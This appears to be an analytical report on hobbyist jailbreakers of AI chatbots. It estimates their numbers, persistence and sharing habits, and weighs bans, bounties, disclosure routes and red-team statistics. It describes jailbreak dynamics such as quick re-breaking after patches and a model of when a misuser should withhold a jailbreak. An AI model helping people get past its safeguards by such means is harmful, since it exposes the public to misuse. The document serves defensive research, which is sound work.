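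*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans and won 42,000 of the appeals. Some of the 11.4 million had therefore done nothing that justified a ban. We can't tell how many from the appeals, because most banned users never appealed. A breakdown of the bans by reason would be much more useful to an assessor than the total, particularly if it separated repeated jailbreak attempts from fraud and spam.

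### Turnout at competitions

Competitions give a rough idea of how many people will put real work into attacking a model when invited. The largest discussed here is a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or about 900 each. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest on the same platform, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts. Incentives other than money can draw a similar number of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in a NIST exercise open to the general public in late 2024.

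Registration counts overstate how many people take part. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 504 people registered and 217 participated. Nearly all of the 217 completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, or roughly 74 people. They were 15% of those who registered.

Contestants are a poor sample of recreational adversaries. Prizes attract professionals who would not attack a chatbot for fun, and rules and deadlines may put off hobbyists who would. The figures mainly show that at least a couple of thousand people have the interest and patience to make hundreds of attempts. They don't give an upper limit, because turnout also depends on how widely a contest is advertised.

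### Surveys and people who joke on them

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, a quarter of regular chatbot users said they had tried to get past a refusal, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Only the 351 people who had met a refusal could answer yes, and about two thirds of them did, so trying to get past a refusal is evidently the normal response to one. The percentages in the paper vary between 25% and 28% because some use all 906 respondents as the base and others only the 834 who answered the question about refusals.

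Weekly users made up 36% of the adults screened, so about 9% of British adults had tried this by mid-2024, even if nobody who used chatbots less often had. These figures are by far the highest in the evidence, partly because the survey counted anyone who had ever tried it, even once.

A survey would be much less reliable for rarer behaviour, such as publishing a jailbreak, because some people, whom survey researchers call mischievous responders, give false answers for fun. Suppose that of 1,000 respondents, one has published a jailbreak and 20 others say yes to anything outrageous. The survey would count 21 publishers, 20 of them falsely. The same 20 people would have little effect on the count for a common behaviour. If 250 of the 1,000 had really tried to get past a refusal, the false answers would raise the count to 270 at most.

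Grosse and Ebert removed 137 of their 1,043 respondents for answering too fast, failing a control question or saying they didn't use chatbots after all. Those checks catch careless respondents but not someone who reads the questions carefully and lies. Three of the remaining respondents said they used Galactica, a Meta model whose public demo had closed in 2022. They may have been joking or confused.

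Jokers are a particular nuisance in this field because a person who spoils a survey for amusement is probably more likely than average to jailbreak a chatbot for amusement. An assessor therefore can't simply discard them as irrelevant. (Some of the 5.6% who told Buckels and colleagues that trolling was their favourite online activity may have been trolling Buckels and colleagues.)

### Estimating the people nobody saw

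Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, they might catch 100, mark them, put them back and later catch another 100. If ten of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population, so the pond holds about 1,000 fish. Researchers also use the method for hidden human populations, such as drug users.

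Anne Chao, a statistician, devised a version that needs only a record of how often each individual turned up. Let *S* be the number of individuals seen at least once, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Chao's estimate of the whole population *N* is

*N* ≥ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The second term estimates *f*₀, the number of individuals never seen. The estimate is high when most of the observed individuals were seen only once, since many others were then probably missed, and low when most were seen repeatedly.

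The formula follows from assuming that each of *N* individuals turns up at random, at the same average rate λ. The expected numbers seen zero, one and two times are then *N*e^−λ, *N*λe^−λ and *N*λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives *N*e^−λ, the expected number never seen. If rates differ between individuals, those with low rates are overrepresented among the unseen and the true number is larger than the formula gives, so the estimate is a lower bound.

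In the data from Shen and colleagues, *S* is 803 and *f*₁ is 632. They don't report *f*₂, but only 171 accounts shared more than once, so *f*₂ is at most 171. The estimate of unseen sharers is therefore at least 632² / (2 × 171), or about 1,168, and the estimated total is at least about 1,970.

The bound would be higher if *f*₂, the number of sharers who posted exactly two jailbreaks, were smaller. The 171 repeat sharers posted about four jailbreaks each on average, so many of them must have posted more than two. If 100 had posted exactly two, the bound would be about 2,800.

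This calculation is better as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the population, partly because it counts accounts rather than people. Someone who posts once on Reddit and once on Discord under different names is counted as two people who each posted once, which raises *f*₁ and inflates the result.

Posting also differs from being captured because one post can change the chance of another. Someone whose first jailbreak wins applause may post again because of it, and someone whose first is ignored may give up. Shen and colleagues tried to collect everything from the channels they studied, so the 1,168 missing accounts are mainly hypothetical accounts that were inclined to post but happened not to that year, rather than people whose posts were overlooked.

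People who never share are a more basic problem. Their rate of sharing is zero, so they can't appear in *f*₁ or *f*₂ however long the researchers watch, and the formula leaves them out. A developer could apply the formula more sensibly to its own records, using accounts that its classifiers flagged for jailbreaking on randomly chosen days, which would at least cover people who attack in private.

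### From a billion users to the publishers

An assessor can combine the evidence by starting with all users and estimating what share passes each stage in a year. The ranges below are judgements. The middle of each is its geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends), which suits ranges whose high end is many times the low end.

| Stage | Share of the previous group | Middle | People left | Share of the uncertainty |
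|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot | – | – | 1 billion | – |
| Try to get past a safeguard | 1–25% | 5% | 50 million | 24% |
| Do so mainly for fun | 20–80% | 40% | 20 million | 4% |
| Spend ten hours or more on it | 0.1–10% | 1% | 200,000 | 48% |
| Find a working method of their own | 5–50% | 16% | 32,000 | 12% |
| Publish it | 5–50% | 16% | 5,000 | 12% |

The survey supports the top of the first range. The bottom is a few times the share of WildChat users who pasted in one of the seven known prompts. For the second range, about half of the survey's jailbreakers mentioned entertainment, but many had other reasons too. In the competition, 34% of active players solved the last task. That is only a rough guide to how many people would find a method, and a well-defended model could be much harder. There is hardly any evidence for the last range.

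Multiplying all the low ends gives five publishers in the world, and multiplying all the high ends gives five million. Neither is believable, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for publishers is roughly 180 to 140,000. For people who spend at least ten hours a year attacking for fun, it is about 11,000 to 3.6 million.

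As a check, if sharing had grown as fast as membership of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the 803 accounts from 2023 would have become about 14,000. That is fairly close to 5,000, given that many of the 803 had shared something other than a working method of their own. But almost any count would fit ranges this wide.

Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the share who make a sustained effort. (The last column compares the squared logarithms of each range's high-to-low ratio.) The survey asked how often people had tried, but "several times" could mean three messages in one evening. Forum posts don't show how many hours people spent, and everybody at a competition has already decided to make an effort, so competitions can't be used to estimate the share.

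A developer could narrow this range by following a random sample of the accounts that attempt a jailbreak and adding up the time each one spends over a year. If that reduced the range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, the range for publishers would shrink to about 350 to 70,000. The developer would still have to judge which accounts belonged to people attacking for fun, but that stage adds only 4% of the uncertainty, so even a poor judgement would have little effect on the estimate.

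## How long they keep going and what makes them stop

Nearly half of the uncertainty about the number of recreational adversaries comes from not knowing how many make a sustained effort. One person might send a hundred messages in an evening and never try again, while another might spend twenty minutes a week on jailbreaks for a year. Someone else might succeed easily for months, then quit the first time a developer fixes a weakness or closes their account.

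People who keep trying within a session can get past a safeguard that fails after many attempts. Those who return week after week have time to notice when a developer changes something. If people come back after being banned, bans reduce the number of accounts but not the number of attackers.

The evidence on single sessions is thin and comes mainly from what hobbyists told Inie and colleagues at a time when attacks nearly always worked. Records are better for longer periods because people leave dated posts.

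### Brief visitors and a lasting core

In the set of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023, the average account shared fewer than two, but 28 accounts (3.5%) kept sharing for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models. An assessor who planned for the average account would not expect someone this persistent.

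The true number of lasting accounts is probably higher than 28. Anyone who first posted after mid-September could not reach 100 days before the collection ended in December, and people can keep attacking in private after they stop sharing.

A model with two groups describes this pattern better than an average. Suppose 1,000 people try jailbreaking for the first time in the same week. Of these, 950 are brief visitors, and half of those still active quit every week. The other 50 are a lasting core, and half of those still active quit every 26 weeks. The share of the 1,000 still active after *t* weeks is

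*S*(*t*) = 0.95 × 2^(−*t*) + 0.05 × 2^(−*t*/26)

This is a survival curve. It falls steeply for about a month and then almost flattens.

| Weeks since first attempt | Brief visitors still active | Core still active | Core as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 4 | 59 | 45 | 43% |
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 92% |
| 26 | 0 | 25 | 100% |

With these invented numbers, 3.4% of people are still active after 100 days, close to the 3.5% in the data from Shen and colleagues. Many other combinations of numbers would fit equally well.

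In this example, people stay for just over three weeks on average, but hardly anybody stays for about that long. Brief visitors stay ten days on average, and the core stays nearly nine months. The core is only 5% of newcomers but accounts for 58% of all weeks of activity. If everyone had the same chance of quitting each week and the overall average stayed the same, fewer than one of the 1,000 newcomers would remain after half a year, instead of 25.

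A person's past persistence is therefore good evidence of how long they will continue. The chance that someone belongs to the core rises from 5% when they arrive to 92% if they are still active after eight weeks. A researcher who interviewed whoever was active would also meet mostly unusually persistent people. If 1,000 newcomers arrived every week, 58% of the people active at any moment would belong to the core.

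### How interest fades

Researchers have studied amateur computer criminals for longer than they have studied jailbreakers. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) studied volunteers who attacked Russian and Ukrainian websites after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They collected about 275,000 valid records of website defacements and 1.7 million records of DDoS attacks, covering the period from two months before the invasion to four months after. They also interviewed two defacers from teams that had been especially active against the two countries.

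Defacements of Russian sites jumped from almost none to 209 on the day of the invasion, and the surge lasted about two weeks. DDoS attacks rose about a week later and stayed high for about a month. One person made 178 of the 209 defacements on the first day, and ten people made 54% of those against Russia after the war began. A few people losing interest could therefore look like the end of a mass movement.

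Few of the people who defaced Russian and Ukrainian sites seem to have cared much about the war. Vu and colleagues classified 46% of their messages as amusement or a bid for reputation, while under 7% supported either country. The 46% is generous because it includes messages that gave only the defacer's name. One interviewee said, "I join fast and leave fast." Interviewees also mentioned running out of targets and fear of arrest, and complained that volunteers who helped Ukraine's organised campaign got no credit.

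The IT Army of Ukraine campaign also shows why membership is a poor measure of persistence. Its Telegram channel shrank from more than 300,000 subscribers to about 200,000 by early 2023. But engagement with its attack instructions had already fallen to about a quarter of its March level by May and June 2022.

These defacers resemble jailbreakers fairly closely. Many act for fun, use ready-made methods and post their successes in public archives. However, both interviewees' teams dated from 2019, and one was still among the ten most active in the world. They had lost interest in Russia and Ukraine but were still interested in defacement. In the same way, jailbreakers might tire of a new model within weeks but continue jailbreaking for years, so one developer would see them leave when they had only moved to another developer's model.

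Defacers also break into other people's websites, and some sell the access they gain. One interviewee said that defacers start for fun and later do it for money. If jailbreakers do the same, some of the core group that persists may no longer be recreational adversaries, and their persistence would be little evidence of how long people keep going for fun.

*Cybercrime is (often) boring* describes people who quit because the work was dull. Collier, Clayton and colleagues combined posts from criminal forums with eleven interviews with people who ran booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars. Running a booter involves answering customers, replacing servers and spending hours scanning for machines to use. It also earns little admiration from other hackers. One operator "lost all motivation" after almost a year.

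Booter operators sell a service, so they are a poor match for people who jailbreak for fun. They are more like someone who maintains a jailbreak website or repairs an old method after every fix. Repeated fixes might turn an enjoyable puzzle into maintenance work and wear out people who would have welcomed a single difficult barrier. This is an inference, and boredom doesn't always make people stop. Collier and colleagues retell the story of Marcus Hutchins, who grew bored with running botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and hosting, and turned to writing malware, which he enjoyed more. He later moved into legitimate security work.

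### Arrests, takedowns and closed forums

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of interventions against booters by comparing weekly DDoS attacks from 2016 to 2019 with the number expected from the trend and the season. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The takedown of Webstresser, a large booter, reduced attacks by 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the takedown, more than doubled, probably in revenge.

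The researchers looked for dips in the number of attacks and then matched them to events, so their percentages describe only interventions that seemed to work. Several arrests and sentences left no visible dip. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers, also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI's operation.

Larger operations had the same problem. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied the seizure of 49 booter domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. More than half of the first group came back, typically within a day, and all of the second group did, typically within two. Their new addresses got 80–90% fewer visitors. But the first round reduced attacks worldwide by only 20–40%, the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted six weeks at most, evidently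 because customers had found other ways to attack.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. A British court also sentenced a young man over a booter in the month the adverts began. That could explain the first few weeks but is unlikely to explain the next five months. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but their effect disappeared soon after they stopped.

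Warning banners on computers that researchers set up for intruders had much less effect than adverts, perhaps because adverts reach people before their first attack. An AI company could try buying adverts beside searches for jailbreaks.

Booter customers, like people who paste in somebody else's jailbreak, don't need much skill. But many want a particular result, such as knocking an opponent out of an online game. Booter customers are also easier to stop than jailbreakers, who don't need to buy their attacks from anyone.

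Closing a forum could affect a hobby differently. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people, and in September 2022 several technology companies withdrew the services that kept it online. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found that the forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Some discussion moved to Telegram, then returned when the forum did. By the end of the year, activity had fallen by about half.

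The most active 9% of members had written about 80% of the posts. Roughly half of them posted again after the disruption, compared with 13% of everyone else. Many of the less active members who didn't return had probably left years before the disruption, because the totals seem to include everyone who had posted since 2013. The two-group model would predict the difference between the groups, but part of it would appear anyway, because people who had stayed for years had more time to become heavy posters.

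Kiwi Farms' members resemble trolls more than jailbreakers, because they want to hurt particular people. The companies also closed a meeting place rather than removing the means of attack. A closer parallel is Reddit's ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025. The HackForums result suggests that such a closure could reduce attacks for a few months, since people who lose a central forum have to search for advice. The Kiwi Farms case suggests that the core members would regroup. Researchers could test this by counting new jailbreaks on other sites before and after the Reddit ban.

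### Account bans

Account bans probably work better on brief visitors than on the core. Suppose a developer bans 100 people, of whom 60 are brief visitors and 40 belong to the core. If 20% of the visitors and 90% of the core open new accounts, 48 people return. The ban roughly halves the number of attackers, but the core's share rises from 40% to 75%. A developer that used banned accounts to count attackers would count most of the core again at the next ban.

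One complaint about bans is that they drive hobbyists to models run at home, where no developer can watch them. This is most plausible for people who want the forbidden output, such as explicit stories. A downloaded model with weak safeguards may give them that output, and they then stop being adversaries because nobody is forbidding it. Someone who wants to beat a famous defence would find a home model a poor substitute, because it has no monitoring to evade and beating it would impress few people. That person is more likely to open another account or attack a rival company's model.

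If so, bans reduce the number of casual attackers and send much of the core elsewhere. The developer can no longer see or record any harm that those who leave still do at home. To learn where banned users go, researchers would have to ask them, preferably in an anonymous survey not run by the developer.

### Bounties and the pleasure of the hobby

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that give access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic calculated that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs about 50 hours. The lowest comes to $30. These rates assume success. If only one in ten people who spent 50 hours succeeded, the average would be $3 to $52 an hour. Many professionals would find that unattractive, but a hobbyist who would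 have spent the time anyway loses nothing.

Much of the hobby produces rude poems or single forbidden answers, and the bounty pays nothing for these, so it is more likely to redirect a few skilled people than to change what most recreational adversaries do. Anthropic also said it would run its monitoring software on participants to test how well the software detects people getting past its defences. The monitoring records could also show how long people keep trying before they give up.

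In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report security weaknesses, for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model. Its announcement also proposed a severity scale for such jailbreaks. Part of the score measures how easily attackers can find the method. A method that is already public gets the full score on this part, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense for measuring danger but not achievement, because a hobbyist could raise a jailbreak's score by publishing it. A company that rewarded or ranked reporters by severity would need to leave this part out.

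Bounties can also increase the number of recreational adversaries. Money attracts people who would never otherwise have tried to jailbreak a chatbot, and they keep their skills when the programme ends. Some may find that they enjoy it and carry on without permission.

Paying hobbyists could also make them less willing to attack models for free. Psychologists have found in other settings that paying people for something they enjoy can have this effect. Some hobbyists would then stop when the payments ended, and the developer would lose the reports they used to make for free. The defacers provide a hint of this. The three most active in the world hardly touched Russian or Ukrainian sites in 2022, and an interviewee said the established defacers were busy making money. But those defacers may have been less interested in play from the start. A developer could test for the effect by choosing participants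 at random from the applicants, then comparing how often the chosen and unchosen applicants attack its models without pay after the programme closes.

### Legal protection for good-faith testers

A company's terms may forbid people from trying to get past its safeguards, even if they intend to report what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules, such as reporting privately and not using what they obtain. It would remove the ambiguity in policies such as OpenAI's in 2023, which invited testing but still threatened a ban.

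Fear of arrest makes some people stop. One of the defacers grew afraid after the attacks got wide news coverage, and quit when others did. Legal protection would presumably keep more of the cautious people testing and bring in others who had never dared to try. More people would attack the system overall, though fewer might do so without permission. Those persuaded to cooperate would probably be the ones who worried most about breaking rules, so risk could fall by less than the number of unauthorized attackers.

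Some people may enjoy breaking the rules more than testing the system. Collier and colleagues discuss a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which a greater sense of risk makes an offence more exciting and success more prestigious. Permission to test would then remove some of the fun, and these people might lose interest or target a company that still forbids testing.

A safe harbour could also protect a serious misuser who claimed to be testing. Rules about conduct are safer than rules about motive, because a company can check whether someone reported a jailbreak within a week but not whether they meant well.

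### Denying attention

Recognition keeps some people going, so developers might discourage them by ignoring them. Shen and colleagues offer some support for this, though they don't show that attention keeps jailbreaks in circulation. They grouped similar jailbreaks into 131 families. The small families, about nine in ten, lasted 42 days and involved two accounts on average, compared with 208 days and 24 accounts for the large ones. The difference could also arise because jailbreaks that work well are more likely both to spread and to last, and because a family with more prompts will tend to cover a longer period even by chance.

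Attempts to suppress something can also draw attention to it. When one of the companies protecting Kiwi Farms dropped it, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold. Vu and colleagues estimate that 1,488 newcomers joined after the disruption, and they soon posted about as often as the remaining core members. Publicly banning a well-known jailbreaker could have a similar effect, particularly if other hobbyists treated the ban as an honour.

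A developer can't stop hobbyists from applauding one another, but it can avoid boasting that nobody can break its system, and it can close accounts without announcing it. Complete silence would be a mistake, because customers and other developers need to know about serious weaknesses. After fixing a weakness, the developer could publish the names of the people who reported it privately. This would give people who want recognition a reason to cooperate, though it might also attract people who had not thought of trying to break the system.

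A developer can sometimes remove the reason to attack. People have long enjoyed tricking chatbots into revealing their system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Anthropic publishes Claude's and doesn't intend to stop people from extracting them, so extracting one doesn't get past any restriction and earns little admiration. Publishing only works for harmless information, but it reduces the number of adversaries without banning or paying anyone.

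## How they learn, share and adapt

When people give up jailbreaking, the methods they have posted remain available to everyone else. An individual usually improves slowly, through practice and feedback, but a community improves whenever any member succeeds and tells the rest. Its progress therefore depends more on its most persistent members than on its average ones.

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 illustrates the difference. For a week, anyone could try to get a specially guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and that four of them got all eight answers, which is one success for every 925 hours. One person working ten hours a week would need nearly two years to put in 925 hours, while the crowd put in that many in less than two days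 on average.

### From one success to many

The cycle usually starts when somebody finds a jailbreak and posts it. Other people copy it, the developer notices and fixes the weakness, and part of the community looks for another. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 one morning in May 2024. By 2:29 that afternoon, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted a prompt on X that got past the model's restrictions, and anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it, according to VentureBeat (2024).

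In an interview for the same article, Pliny said that no developer had ever fully repaired one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or small changes of wording would usually get a method working again after it seemed to have stopped. Pliny has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer can easily block one text without removing the weakness behind it, and finding another that works may then take minutes.

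Publishing an attack cuts the effort it takes so much that it can distort measurements of safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The second model had better defences, but the expert also had to invent a new attack for it, having found and applied one that was already public on the first. A single post describing the new attack could have cut the second time to minutes as well, so the seven-hour figure applies to an expert with no published attack to copy.

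The community also still knows other methods after a developer patches one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. With that many available, a hobbyist whose preferred jailbreak stops working can try others.

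How far a discovery spreads depends on the form in which people share it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes rating jailbreaks partly on "diffusion", much as Anthropic's severity scale does. The lowest level is a method that only one sophisticated team can use, and the highest is a published prompt that anyone can paste, like Pliny's GPT-4o post.

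### Four successes in 339

Anthropic gave the results of the challenge in its May 2025 safeguards report. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. People who had answered some questions still had to work on the others. Those with seven answers spent at least three more hours on the eighth, and those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader.

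When success is this rare, a small red team can easily miss it. If each tester independently has a 4-in-339 chance, the chance that 50 testers all fail is

(1 − 4/339)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55

A developer who engaged 50 people from this pool would have a 55% chance of seeing them all fail, and might then conclude that nobody could beat the safeguards. The developer would need about 250 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The 55% figure is uncertain because the success rate comes from four cases. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 3%, so the chance that 50 people all fail could be from 22% to 85%.

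Universal jailbreaks were rarer still. Anthropic judged one of the four winning entries clearly universal and another borderline. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a team of 50 would have an 86% chance of finding none. In an earlier trial of a prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found none, but at the same rate a group that size would have a 58% chance of that result. The earlier trial used a different system and ten questions instead of eight, but its result is still weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the version people later beat.

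These calculations treat testers as interchangeable and ignore how much effort each one made. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours each, while the fastest winner needed about 33. If the four winners used about 200 hours in total, the other 335 participants shared about 3,500, so at most 106 of them can have worked for 33 hours. The success rate among people who worked that long was therefore at least 4 in 110, or 3.6%. At that rate, the chance that fifty such testers would all fail is at most 16%. Many of the 335 may have failed simply because they stopped early.

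A small red team that persists is therefore a better guide than the 55% suggests. Even a large team is a worse guide if it is engaged for only an afternoon, because nobody in the challenge succeeded in under 33 hours.

The participants were not fully independent either. One winning entrant was a team of two. All four winners finished on the sixth or seventh day, which would happen less than 1% of the time if finishing times were independent and spread evenly over the week. They might have traded hints, but 33 hours of work takes most people several days, and the prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that Anthropic announced on the third day could have motivated everyone at the same time.

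Red-team testers who pool partial results may succeed where none of them would have alone, but 50 colleagues with the same training may all overlook the same weakness. If those 50 were only as effective as ten independent testers, the chance of finding nothing would rise from 55% to 89%. A developer that reports a red-teaming result should say how many testers there were, how long each one worked and whether they worked together.

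Learning was also easier in the challenge than it would be for a serious misuser. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so nothing participants learned went out of date.

### Retraining on earlier attacks

Defenders can also learn from a single successful attack. Anthropic tested how well by splitting about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming in half by date. It used language models to write variations on the attacks in the first half, then trained a classifier on them. The share of attacks in the second half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

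Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. The new classifier also raised more false alarms on some harmless test sets. On a set of advanced biology questions, for example, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless biology would mostly solve this.

The experiment is a good imitation of what happens when people copy a published jailbreak and change a few words. It is much worse at imitating how people search for new attacks after a repair, because the people who wrote the later attacks were trying to beat the old classifier and never had a chance to probe the new one. Many of their prompts probably also resembled the earlier ones, since people who work on a problem for weeks tend to send many versions of the same idea.

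The average success rate also understates what a community can do with the attacks that still work. Across roughly 8,000 later prompts, a success rate of 11% means about 880 successes, and a rate of 0.53% means about 42. People copy what they have seen work, so if one of those 42 became public, others could use it until it was fixed, however many other prompts had failed. Anthropic expects to handle many weaknesses within one to ten days and says that deeper ones could take weeks or months.

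The company expected jailbreakers to develop new methods as classifiers became common, and wrote that the overall balance "remains to be seen".

### The balance in 2026

In January 2026 the defenders seemed to be ahead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a later version of Anthropic's system. No attack got answers as detailed as an undefended model's to all eight target questions. CNAS adds that the testers made 198,000 attempts.

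This is a good result, but 1,700 hours is less than half the effort that went into the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours, as they did in the challenge, a 1,700-hour test would find none 63% of the time. Attackers also faced a stricter standard in the newer test, because an answer could pass in the challenge with less detail than an undefended model typically gave.

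Attackers then had several quick successes. CNAS describes an automated method that AISI developed in February, which became the strongest available against models whose inner workings are secret. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It took hours to jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 in single exchanges and days to extend the method to longer tasks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reports that in July AISI, which had privileged access before release, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 that "were often developed within hours".

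Developers have responded with their own automation. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from its automated red-teaming to widen the coverage of GPT-5.6's safeguards. It reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Experts often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6, so a significantly more robust model could still be broken within days.

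CNAS sees the advantage shifting from defenders to attackers in the first half of the year. Part of the shift is probably real, but the tests measured different things. Anthropic developed its classifiers to guard information about chemical, biological and similar weapons, whereas the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks unlocked help with hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. This difference between subjects is also why a model can look secure in its developer's documents while people on X post its failures within a day.

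Davies says that over two years of testing, his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. He expects attacks to keep getting more complex, at least where dedicated people are trying. If he is right, fewer hobbyists will be able to find a universal jailbreak in a well-defended domain, and the risk from the hobby will depend more on what those who can do so do with what they find.

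### Publish, report, withhold or sell

Pliny usually publishes new jailbreaks. In a VentureBeat interview, Pliny described intensely disliking being told that something is impossible, and called each new jailbreak "a personal victory" over the researchers and resources on the other side. In August 2025, Pliny announced on X a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. OpenAI was running a $500,000 red-teaming challenge at the time, and Dataconomy (2025) notes that Pliny made the findings public instead of submitting them privately. People can download and run GPT-OSS themselves, so OpenAI could not fix the copies they already had.

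Pliny is only partly a recreational adversary. The interview also mentions freedom of information, a belief that guardrails are mostly futile, and contract work that includes red-teaming. All of these are reasons to publish, since a public jailbreak spreads Pliny's views and presumably advertises the contract work. Pliny argues that disclosure helps developers do their job, but it also helps people who copy the jailbreaks.

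Hobbyists also gain more status by posting quickly. A jailbreak posted on launch day gets more attention than the same one posted a month later, and anyone who waits may see a rival post first. Hobbyists can try to get the credit without giving strangers anything to copy by announcing a jailbreak but keeping the method private. Such claims are hard to check. When an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Someone whose claim is doubted has a reason to publish proof. Even an unproven claim may encourage others to search, because it suggests that a jailbreak exists.

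Reporting a weakness privately is often harder than posting it publicly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting weaknesses and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that among leading developers only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

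The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign an indefinite confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers would rather publish on X. Both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but their account fits what hobbyists say they want. Participants who accept a confidential payment give up the audience they could reach by publishing. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement and lets participants publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. These terms should suit recognition-seekers better, and Anthropic could check by comparing how many known jailbreakers report to each programme.

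A serious misuser has no use for applause, and every use of a jailbreak risks exposing it to repair. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of when such a person should act. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, while the value of misusing the best model grows by one unit every τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with acting now, is

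*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The expected value is highest when the attacker waits Δ = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or doesn't wait if that is negative. The essay takes τ as 4.3 months, the recent doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. If jailbreaks last a year on average in this sense (*h* = 12), the best wait is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. If *h* is below three months, waiting lowers the expected value.

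The model assumes a patient attacker and a value that grows steadily, and there is no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. But it does show a bias in what developers see, because those attacks come disproportionately from people who want to be seen. Public jailbreaks may therefore make safeguards look stronger than they are against attackers who hide.

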